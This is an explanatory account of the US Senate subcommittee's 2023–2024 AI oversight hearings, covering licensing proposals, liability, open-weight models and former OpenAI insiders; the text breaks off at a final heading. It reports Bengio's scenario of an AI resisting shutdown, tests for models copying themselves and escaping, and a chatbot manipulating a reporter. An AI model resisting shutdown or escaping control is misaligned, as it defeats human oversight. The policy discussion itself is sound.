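# The Senate Privacy, Technology and the Law Subcommittee's AI Oversight Hearings

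## The subcommittee and its first AI hearing, May 2023

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, part of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, covers data privacy and the law governing technology companies. In 2023 and 2024 it held six hearings on how the federal government should regulate artificial intelligence. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had been his state's attorney general for 20 years, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. The two planned the series together, and *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) presented them as equals.

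Senators can use a hearing to put witnesses under oath, make executives answer questions in public, and find ideas for bills. The hearing itself cannot make law, which takes a vote of both chambers and, normally, the president's signature.

Blumenthal and Hawley both came to AI with social media in mind. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post, and many senators had come to regret it. Blumenthal said in his opening statement that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the threats became real (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Hawley worried more about the platforms' business of competing for attention, and he expected AI models with access to everyone's personal data to make that competition far worse. His preferred remedy was a private right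 of action, which would let harmed people sue a company themselves without waiting for a regulator.

The first hearing, on May 16, 2023, began with a recording in which a voice that sounded like Blumenthal's warned of "the unbridled exploitation of personal data" and of technology outpacing regulation. Software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the program had produced an endorsement of Vladimir Putin or of Ukraine's surrender.

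Other senators had also tested AI tools. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and the draft sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. This is arguably more worrying than the clone of Blumenthal's voice, which someone made deliberately, because nobody had asked ChatGPT for a false address.

### Three proposals

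Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had long criticized the methods behind systems like ChatGPT. All three wanted regulation. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them." The witnesses disagreed about whether the law should apply to powerful models, mass releases, or risky uses.

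| Witness | What would trigger regulation | What a company would have to do | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A model above a set level of capability | Get a license, pass tests for dangerous capabilities, submit to independent audits | A new federal agency with power to withdraw the license |
| Marcus | Release to a very large public, on the order of 100 million people | Show before release that the benefits outweigh the harms | A new cabinet-level agency with power to recall products, and in time an international body |
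| Montgomery | A high-risk use, such as elections | Assess the impact, test for bias, disclose training data and performance | Existing regulators, each in its own field |

Altman proposed a licensing regime under which a company would need government permission, which could be withdrawn, to develop or release certain models. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked him which models would require a license. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the government would have to keep adjusting the threshold, for example as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities. When pressed for examples, he named a model that can manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and one that could help create novel biological agents.

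The manipulation threshold is hard to reconcile with the rest of Altman's testimony. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what models could do in 2023. OpenAI uses that term for AI that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people do. Yet he had already told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to persuade and manipulate was among his greatest concerns, with an election a year away. Marcus added that a study, not yet peer reviewed, had found that opinionated language models changed their users' views. Taken literally, the threshold might have covered GPT-4, the model OpenAI was then selling. Altman had improvised it at Ossoff's request. In written answers five weeks later, *Questions for the Record* (2023), he called the definition an open question and limited licensing to "future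 generations of the most highly capable foundation models," meaning large general-purpose models on which other products run.

Marcus modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews a medicine before anyone may sell it. If a company plans to put a product in front of 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." Outside scientists would examine the company's safety case, and a "nimble" agency would keep monitoring the product after release. He also wanted public money for research on trustworthy AI. His threshold of 100 million people also had a gap. The product that frightened him most was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a model use the internet and write source code. Outsiders had built it within weeks of OpenAI's release of plug-ins for ChatGPT. Marcus wanted an agency to check such software before release, but the threshold would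 probably not have covered it.

Marcus's proposal for an international body was less developed. He mentioned CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a template for neutral research on AI safety, and separately proposed a global agency, partly because companies would not want to train a different model for each country's rules. When Durbin asked how such a body could get authority over everyone, Marcus said the question was above his pay grade. Altman, more practically, said the United States had leverage through the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive AI chips and its power over the companies, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

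Montgomery argued for what IBM calls precision regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than for the technology itself. Congress would define the high-risk uses, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. She thought the EU's AI Act, then still in draft, was close to this idea.

### The proposals under questioning

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked whether AI tools should need a license too, and whether an agency should be able to take it away. Altman said yes to both, and Marcus also backed an agency. Montgomery said she did not think the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, but that "some" tools might need a license. Graham said he did not understand how anyone could hold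 that view about what might be the most transformative technology ever.

Two colleagues offered better arguments than his incredulity. Chris Coons of Delaware said that the existing regulators lacked both money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono pointed out that the same chatbot can write a joke or help commit election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at uses would struggle to tell the two apart in advance. Her time ran out before Montgomery could reply. The objection is serious for general-purpose models, whose makers do not know what their customers will do with them, but it has less force for a program that a bank buys to decide on loans. When Cory Booker of New Jersey later asked whether she could at least imagine the need for a specialized agency, Montgomery answered "Oh, absolutely," but then spoke more about skills and resources than about a new institution.

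Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, was wary of relying too heavily on a new agency. He warned that Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had scientific expertise as well as money.

John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted specific proposals. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it anyway and do damage, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone. He then asked what each of them would do as king or queen for a day. Montgomery talked about transparency and governance until Kennedy interrupted to ask which rules, and by whom. Marcus and Altman each gave him three numbered proposals. Marcus proposed prior review, monitoring and research funding. Altman's proposals are listed in the table. His second was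 a set of tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape "into the wild."

Kennedy followed up in writing to ask for the list of tests. Altman enclosed OpenAI's published account of the risks it had examined in GPT-4, and explained that a safety board reviewed models likely to have significantly greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as the share of requests in a risk category that a model must refuse. At other times it used "more holistic and qualitative criteria," such as whether its understanding of the risks had settled. The licensing regime Altman proposed depended on a list of tests that a federal agency could apply to an unwilling applicant, and his reply did not provide one, though OpenAI's approach may have been sensible for a company in 2023. He wrote that standardized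 evaluations were still an area of active research.

Hawley doubted that an agency would work. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He suggested that Congress create a federal private right of action, open to class actions, for anyone harmed by an AI system, for example through false medical or election information. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue. Hawley answered that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but that he knew of no federal statute guaranteeing people harmed by generative AI the right to sue.

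Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more, and that the law could do little about mass-produced misinformation, where a foreign actor might issue billions of false items and no single one does much damage. Hawley wondered whether courts could be slower than Congress, and said that even the threat of a suit was powerful. He had a point where there is an identifiable victim. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice can show an injury, and a company that expects to pay for such injuries has a reason to prevent them. But an election flooded with falsehoods has no obvious plaintiff, and a lawsuit would come too late to prevent the worst dangers, which Altman gave as his reason for licensing.

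It was unclear how far Section 230 covered AI. Graham explained the law by saying that if someone slanders you on a billboard, you can sue that person but not the company that owns the billboard. He then described a mother who reports three times that users of an app are bullying her child, gets no response, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. None of the witnesses wanted that repeated with AI. Marcus drew the legally important distinction between reproducing other people's content and generating new content, as a chatbot does. Altman did not claim Section 230's protection for OpenAI and said that the law was not "even the right framework." Marcus later cautioned that nobody knew for certain whether it applied. Hawley thought Congress could easily say that it did not, which a later bill tried to do.

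In his written answers, Altman favored dividing liability among the AI company, the businesses that build on its models and the users, according to what each controls. In his view, a court or legislature should ask whether the developer had set clear rules and reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had worked around them. The principle is defensible, but it would also give OpenAI a defense in many of the suits Hawley had in mind.

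Hawley also asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus, who had signed it, said he had done so "spiritually, not literally," and that his real concern was mass release without outside review. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he opposed a pause of fixed length and favored audits and safety standards instead. Blumenthal worried that foreign rivals would keep developing AI during a pause, and Booker said that nobody was going to pause.

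The senators and witnesses spent surprisingly little time on the gravest risk, human extinction. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus said he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear and pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry might "cause significant harm to the world," and said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong." He did not mention extinction, and no senator asked him to be more specific. Near the end, he said that most of the discussion had concerned current risks and that more capable systems, "maybe not super far" away, also needed attention. Marcus vouched for the sincerity of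 Altman's fears.

### Altman's interests and the charge of regulatory capture

When Kennedy remarked that Altman must make a lot of money, Altman replied, "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. The exchange helped Altman appear to have nothing to gain, but his answer about equity covered only OpenAI itself. Kennedy did not ask whether he controlled any investment fund connected with the company or had an indirect stake through one, and Altman did not raise the subject. A chief executive can also want his company to prosper without owning shares in it. OpenAI had large commercial commitments by then, and Marcus had told the senators that it was "largely beholden to Microsoft," its main backer.

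This raised the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it governs, for example by keeping out competitors. Hawley raised it against agencies in general, saying they "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." When Peter Welch of Vermont asked about the perils of a new agency, Marcus said that under capture the government appears to act but little changes, and the burden is so heavy that only the big companies can carry it. Blumenthal made a similar point about rules that let "the big guys" get bigger. None of them accused Altman of planning this, and Marcus ended his remark by saying that he fully agreed with everything Altman had said.

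Altman had just given Welch a version of the same warning. He said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and Congress should avoid a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't." He had already told Ossoff that startups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, should work under a different framework. He thought they would still have to comply with some rules, since smaller models could also cause great harm.

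The reply answers part of the charge. Firms well below the threshold would not need a license, so the scheme would not have driven out the many companies that build modest models or products on top of OpenAI's. But a small firm would have needed its first license just as it began to compete with OpenAI. Booker worried that a few companies, backed by Microsoft and Google, would control the technology, and Marcus spoke of "technocracy combined with oligarchy." Altman accepted that only a small number of companies would be able to train the most advanced models, because of the cost, and saw an advantage in having fewer of them to watch. He argued that OpenAI was spreading the benefits by letting thousands of outside developers build on its models cheaply, though those developers would still depend on terms set by the models' few owners. Booker had heard such promises about earlier technologies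 and was not persuaded.

Even with the exemption, a regulator could still be captured if it came to depend on the industry for its staff and methods. Altman said he hoped to build the safety standards on those OpenAI had developed for GPT-4, and when Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to send recommendations. Both responses were natural, since the expertise was in the industry, but they also show why Blumenthal kept bringing up the agency's own scientists.

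OpenAI's dealings with the European Union test its sincerity, because there the company faced an actual bill. Billy Perrigo, a reporter for Time, obtained records of these dealings through freedom of information requests. His article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) described a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022. The draft AI Act imposed strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight on "high risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was "not a high-risk system" in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and it asked to exempt some uses in education and employment.

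The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI's influence is hard to measure because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes. The Parliament also put some lighter duties on the makers of foundation models, including risk assessments and disclosure about copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported creating a separate category for these models, and that it had commented at policymakers' request on a draft that had since changed substantially.

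These documents do not contradict Altman's testimony. OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before the hearing, and a company can consistently hold that GPT-3 needs no special regulation while a far stronger successor needs a license. OpenAI's position in Brussels, that the law should regulate uses and leave the general-purpose model alone, was closer to Montgomery's than to Altman's. It is still awkward for Altman that OpenAI welcomed strict rules for models that did not yet exist and resisted them for products it already sold. In the same month as the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and then said that it had no plans to leave. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed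 to make those measures the legal minimum.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not train its models on songwriters' copyrighted work without their consent, which would have restricted the company immediately. Altman said that creators deserved control over their work and should benefit from the technology, but he did not make the promise. He was more willing to support other immediate measures: independent audits, labels on AI-generated images and a right for users to keep their data out of training. The audits would have given outsiders a role in OpenAI's own process. His prepared statement had also endorsed testing models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress from Massachusetts, later quoted that passage to him in a letter that cited warnings from OpenAI insiders in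 June 2024.

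## The July 2023 testimony and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Three weeks after Altman proposed his licensing regime, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak of LLaMA, a large language model. Meta had let approved researchers download the model in February 2023. Within days someone had posted all of it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy it and no regulator could have recalled it. In the letter, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) published, the senators wrote that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk of such a leak. They gave the company nine days to answer nine questions.

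Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved to use LLaMA, how it had vetted them, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had since tried to trace the leaked copies. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers instead of giving them copies, whether it had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to release, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' posts.

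As an example of what worried them, the senators said that LLaMA had complied with a request to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money, while ChatGPT had refused. They admitted that people had also used ChatGPT for fraud and malware, but said OpenAI could respond to abuse by changing its model. At the subcommittee's July hearing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained that a company that runs its own model can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but can't do any of this once others are running their own copies.

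Open-weight models are hard to license because their trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and modify them. The government can withdraw the developer's license, but existing copies will still work. A regulator would have to judge the model before release and predict how others might modify it. Yoshua Bengio, another July witness, said that training a large model cost about $100 million, while adapting a published one to behave like an internet troll was very cheap.

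VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" and part of a "politics of intimidation." He argued that officials dislike open-source software because they cannot easily control it, and that some of its commercial rivals would like it to disappear. The senators had conceded much of the case for openness, including that it lets outsiders find flaws and keeps a few corporations from dominating the field. Still, a company could reasonably read such questions as a warning, because the two senators asking them were planning to write the law.

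### Three scientists' warnings, July 2023

By the hearing of July 25, 2023, Blumenthal had overcome much of his wariness about a new agency. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told the witnesses that he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency," and that it should both write rules and pay for research into countermeasures. He still expected industries to capture their regulators, and he wanted private rights of action as a check. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable."

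The witnesses were Amodei, whose company makes the chatbot Claude; Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. All three had signed a statement in May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The senators had barely discussed that risk with Altman, but the chair raised it in his opening remarks at the July hearing.

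Amodei focused on a nearer danger, that AI could help people misuse biology. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described a six-month study of this risk by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The study found that the models of 2023 could supply some of that knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably." Extrapolating from these results, Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards from companies and governments, models would supply all the missing knowledge within two to three years and enable many more people to carry out a large-scale attack.

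The extrapolation rested on growth in the inputs to training. By Amodei's figures, the number of chips used was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these give roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year. That is a good reason to expect much better models, but it cannot show when a model will master a particular laboratory procedure. Amodei kept the biological findings deliberately vague and offered senators a private briefing. The secrecy was understandable, but it left the public with no test scores to examine, only his report that the officials he had briefed found the results disquieting.

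The forecast period ended in July 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reported a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the early end of Amodei's forecast, at least for beginners, although a trial of that size could miss a modest effect and did not test people who already had some training. But in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for non-novel weapons. This was a company's judgment of its own product, and it falls well short of showing that a beginner could build a weapon with the model's help. Amodei was probably too early about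 novices but roughly right about the direction. His forecast assumed that nobody added safeguards, so the absence of an attack would not refute it.

He made three recommendations:

- **Secure the supply chain**, from chipmaking equipment to the servers that hold finished models, so that adversaries can neither buy the technology nor steal it.
- **Require tests** of new models at regular points during training and again before release, with threats to national security first. Amodei accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.
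- **Pay for research on measurement**, mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that already specialized in it.

The last of these addressed the lack of agreed tests that had weakened Altman's proposal. Amodei said that without a way to measure the risks, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp." He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened quickly. Hawley was more interested in who controlled Anthropic, and got Amodei to agree that press reports of a $300 million investment by Google, for a stake of at least 10 percent, sounded broadly correct.

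*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) groups the conditions for major harm under four headings: who has access to a powerful AI system, how far its goals depart from what people intended, how intellectually capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. As an example of the last, a system that runs a building's heating can do less damage than one that controls weapons, however intelligent it is. Governments could reduce the danger by acting on any of the four, so the headings gave the senators a way to sort the policies.

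He compared the problem of giving an AI system goals to writing a contract. Nobody can write down every circumstance in advance, so a contractor can follow the letter of an agreement and still defeat its purpose. An AI system given a goal might similarly work out that it cannot achieve the goal if someone turns it off, and resist being turned off. Bengio thought this kind of loss of control could emerge within a few years.

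Bengio's proposals followed the four headings. Companies and individuals would need licenses to work with highly capable systems, developers would register any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and independent auditors would check for harm. The law would restrict powerful systems' access to the internet. He also wanted an international treaty supported by a UN agency, and a network of nonprofit laboratories in several countries to develop defenses against rogue AI. He saw that licensing could concentrate power, and suggested requiring a substantial share of license holders to work for the public good.

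Bengio suggested strict requirements or outright bans on advanced AI systems built with methods known to give them goals of their own, and he named reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Developers were already using a form of it to make chatbots more polite and less dangerous, so a ban would have needed a careful exception for that use. He also told Blumenthal that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100." He did not show how he calculated the figure, so it is best taken as a measure of his confidence.

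Russell made the fullest case for a regulator. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he argued that an agency would bring expertise into government, give the United States one voice in international talks, and write new rules faster than Congress could. The European Union had drafted its AI Act without considering large language models and then had to add a section on them. Russell did not think licensing had to be burdensome. He wrote that a restaurant needs about ten permits to open, and some 50,000 new ones open in the United States every year. The comparison addresses the paperwork but not the harder problem of proving that a system is safe. Inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like, but Russell himself wrote that nobody yet knew how to define a safety test that would single out the AI systems posing an existential risk.

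Russell proposed that Congress list plainly unacceptable behaviors and take any system that shows them off the market. His list included copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists make biological weapons and defaming real people. The product would stay off the market until the company could demonstrate that the system would never do the same thing again. Developers would also have to build in an off switch and use it if a system began to replicate. Russell accepted that a system could meet all these requirements and still be dangerous. He mainly wanted companies to spend some of their own money on understanding their models, which he expected them to do if a recall could put them out of business. By the figures he had seen, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AGI start-ups, and no agency could match that.

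The rule on defamation shows how severe the scheme was. Russell's testimony described ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment finding against a law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Under his rule, ChatGPT would have had to leave the market in 2023, and its developers could hardly have promised to prevent further errors, since they could not fully explain the ones it had made. Russell said that difficulty was "no excuse." A legislature might well accept that answer for bioweapons but not for libel, which courts already handle with damages.

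A recall also does not work for a model that has leaked. Russell thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software, so he proposed controlling the hardware instead. Chips would not run any program without proof that it was safe. He admitted that this would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

### The one-page framework

In September 2023 Senator Blumenthal's office published his and Hawley's one-page plan, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Its first part would create an independent oversight body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. This combined Altman's approach with IBM's, since a company could need a license because of either the model itself or its use. The body's staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, which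 partly addressed concerns about regulatory capture.

The part on legal accountability was closest to what Hawley had wanted in May. Both the oversight body and injured people could take a company to court when its AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognized harm. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI. It would also prohibit some harms that were already appearing, including nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

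On national security, the senators proposed export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The transparency section would require developers to disclose their models' training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and would give users a right to know when they were dealing with AI. The last section, on consumers and children, would give people control over their personal data, strictly limit generative AI involving children, and establish a right to have a human review important decisions made by a machine.

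Under the framework, a company about to release a model as capable as GPT-4 would register with the oversight body and supply information about the model. To hold a license, it would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance, and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit the company. At release, the company would give its customers a plain account of the model's weaknesses, give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate it, and mark any deepfakes the model produced. Serious failures would be recorded in a public database, and victims could sue.

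The framework lacked many of the details that would determine whether it worked. Blumenthal and Hawley did not say how a company would know that its model was "sophisticated," and they adopted neither of the thresholds Altman had suggested. They required a testing program without naming a test or a passing score, so a company could conceivably have kept its license after an alarming result. The licensing body could audit companies and, by implication, refuse them a license, but the senators did not say whether it could stop a training run or order a recall, which Russell had thought essential. They also did not say whether a company would need the license to train a model, to release it, or both.

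The framework's most surprising omission is open-weight models, since it came three months after the letter to Meta. A company that published a model's parameters could test the model beforehand and describe its training data, but it could not report incidents it never saw or ensure that other people's modified copies still marked their deepfakes. The framework also does not indicate who would need a license for a modified copy. A one-page document could not cover everything, and Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and wanted criticism.

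### Testing the framework, September 2023

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported the framework most warmly at the subcommittee's third hearing, on September 12, 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he called licensing "indispensable" for the most advanced models and the riskiest uses, but he did not want one agency to do everything. He wanted the Food and Drug Administration to keep approving medicines and learn to assess the AI in them.

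Ossoff, who had pressed Altman on thresholds in May, asked Smith who would need the license. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy, and compared it to the certificate that Boeing needs before an airline can fly a new plane. A developer might also have to tell the authorities when it started and finished training a model. His answer was clearer than anything in the written framework, but he also described a problem with simple thresholds. An academic might build a small open-source model that does only four things well, with few chips and little data, and one of the four might be helping to create a virus that could spread around the world. A rule based on computing power would miss this model, while a rule broad enough to cover it could burden thousands of harmless projects. Smith called this a conundrum and did not claim to have solved it.

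He also argued for safety brakes on any AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid or the water supply. He meant something like a household circuit breaker, which cuts the power when something goes wrong. The framework uses the same term, but its examples are notice to consumers and human review of decisions, which are useful to someone whom a bank's software has turned down for a loan but would not shut down a malfunctioning power grid.

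Hawley asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's existing chatbot, Bing Chat. He said the minimum was 13 and reminded Smith that the chatbot had urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Smith said that Microsoft had fixed the fault by the next day and that he did not want to deny an eighth grader help with algebra. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith replied that he was not asking for trust and that this was "why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Smith's point about algebra was fair, but like Altman before him, he was more willing to endorse a future license than to accept a new limit immediately.

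William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, doubted the danger that had dominated the July hearing. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality," because an AI system is a program that produces an output, and people decide what to connect that output to. He said people should keep a human between the system and anything that could do grave harm. This is sound advice for a power station, but it assumes that everyone will follow it, even developers who could save money by removing the human. People using Auto-GPT, the software that had frightened Marcus in May, were already letting a model act without waiting for human input. Amodei had told the subcommittee in July that such systems were not yet very effective, but that he worried about where they were heading.

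He was more persuasive on enforcement. He said that the parameters of even a very large model fit on a big USB drive, and that people who could not train models in the United States would train them elsewhere. He concluded that governments could effectively regulate only the use and deployment of AI. He also denied that any country controlled a chokepoint, saying that other firms could make AI chips. Russell had told the senators nearly the opposite, that very few producers could make the most advanced chips, in factories costing tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia had an obvious interest in denying a chokepoint in chips, because it would be the natural place to apply export controls to the company's products.

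Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits, transparency, work on bias and ethical principles "half measures" that are necessary but not sufficient, and that can create the illusion that lawmakers have done enough. He argued that companies turn audits and assessments into box-checking while the business model that causes the harm continues. Knowing how a harmful system works does not stop the harm, he said, and a facial recognition system that works equally well on every race is a better tool for surveillance. He wanted lawmakers to hold companies liable for defective design, impose duties of loyalty and care toward the people whose data they use, and ban some practices entirely, including emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public places.

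Hartzog's criticism applies to much of the framework. The four programs required of a licensed company are all procedures, and a company could follow each one faithfully while selling a harmful product. The difference is clearest with facial recognition, since the senators would have licensed it and Hartzog would have prohibited much of it. But he also praised the senators for using many tools, and the lawsuits and direct prohibitions in their plan are not half measures in his sense, because they would make harm expensive or illegal whatever paperwork a company had filed. Congress could also have enacted those parts without first building an agency or defining a threshold.

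The case for licensing was strongest for the few very expensive models that companies keep on their own servers, because a regulator could find the developer and withdraw permission. It was weaker for smaller, cheaper models that are easier to copy, and no witness offered a way to license these without either missing dangerous models or obstructing ordinary research.

The next day Smith was due at a private forum for senators organized by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader. Hawley thanked him for being willing to answer questions in public as well, and said "that's the way that this ought to be done." Blumenthal, more diplomatically, called Schumer's AI Insight Forums complementary to the subcommittee's work and hoped that other participants would come and testify. The forums covered some of the same topics as the hearings. For a December 6 session about "doomsday scenarios," Russell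 submitted a paper, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), that drew partly on his July testimony. Schumer's office published the statement, but the public could not watch the forum's discussions as it could watch Hawley argue with Smith over 13-year-olds or Ossoff try to find out who would need a license.

Blumenthal said in September that he hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. Kennedy thought Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and expected small steps. Parts of the plan were already moving as separate bills. Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced one on Section 230 in June, and Klobuchar and Hawley announced one against deceptive AI content in elections on the day of the hearing.

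## The September 2024 hearing with former company insiders

When Altman told the subcommittee in May 2023 how OpenAI tested its models before release, the senators had no independent way to check his account. For their sixth and last AI hearing of that Congress, on September 17, 2024, they called three former employees of AI companies and a former member of OpenAI's board. According to the *Transcript* that Hendrix (2024) edited for Tech Policy Press, Hawley complained that executives who testified always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying." Blumenthal recalled that Altman had sat in his office and assured him there would be guardrails. He now wanted to hear from people who had seen where the companies did well on safety and where they fell short.

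The new witnesses had less money at stake, but they still had interests of their own. Helen Toner had lost a boardroom fight with Altman, and Margaret Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. No current executive testified beside them to dispute what they said.

### What had happened at OpenAI

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Toner left the board. Axios, in *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), called her one of the leaders of the failed effort to oust him. She later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

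OpenAI gave a different account in March 2024, when it announced that an outside law firm had reviewed the events and blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because directors who believe a chief executive is misinforming them about safety procedures can lose trust in him without thinking any particular product is dangerous.

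Safety staff then began to leave. William Saunders, a researcher, resigned in February 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left for Anthropic in May. He wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities "until we finally reached a breaking point." His former team, which had been looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than the people supervising them, no longer existed by the time of the hearing.

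Former employees also found it hard to speak openly about why they had left. Saunders told the subcommittee that OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and anyone who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk.

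OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements in May 2024. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known of it. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, employees deciding whether to sign could not have known that it wouldn't.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Saunders signed it and attached it to his testimony. The letter asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected, and not to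 retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

### Toner and Saunders on OpenAI

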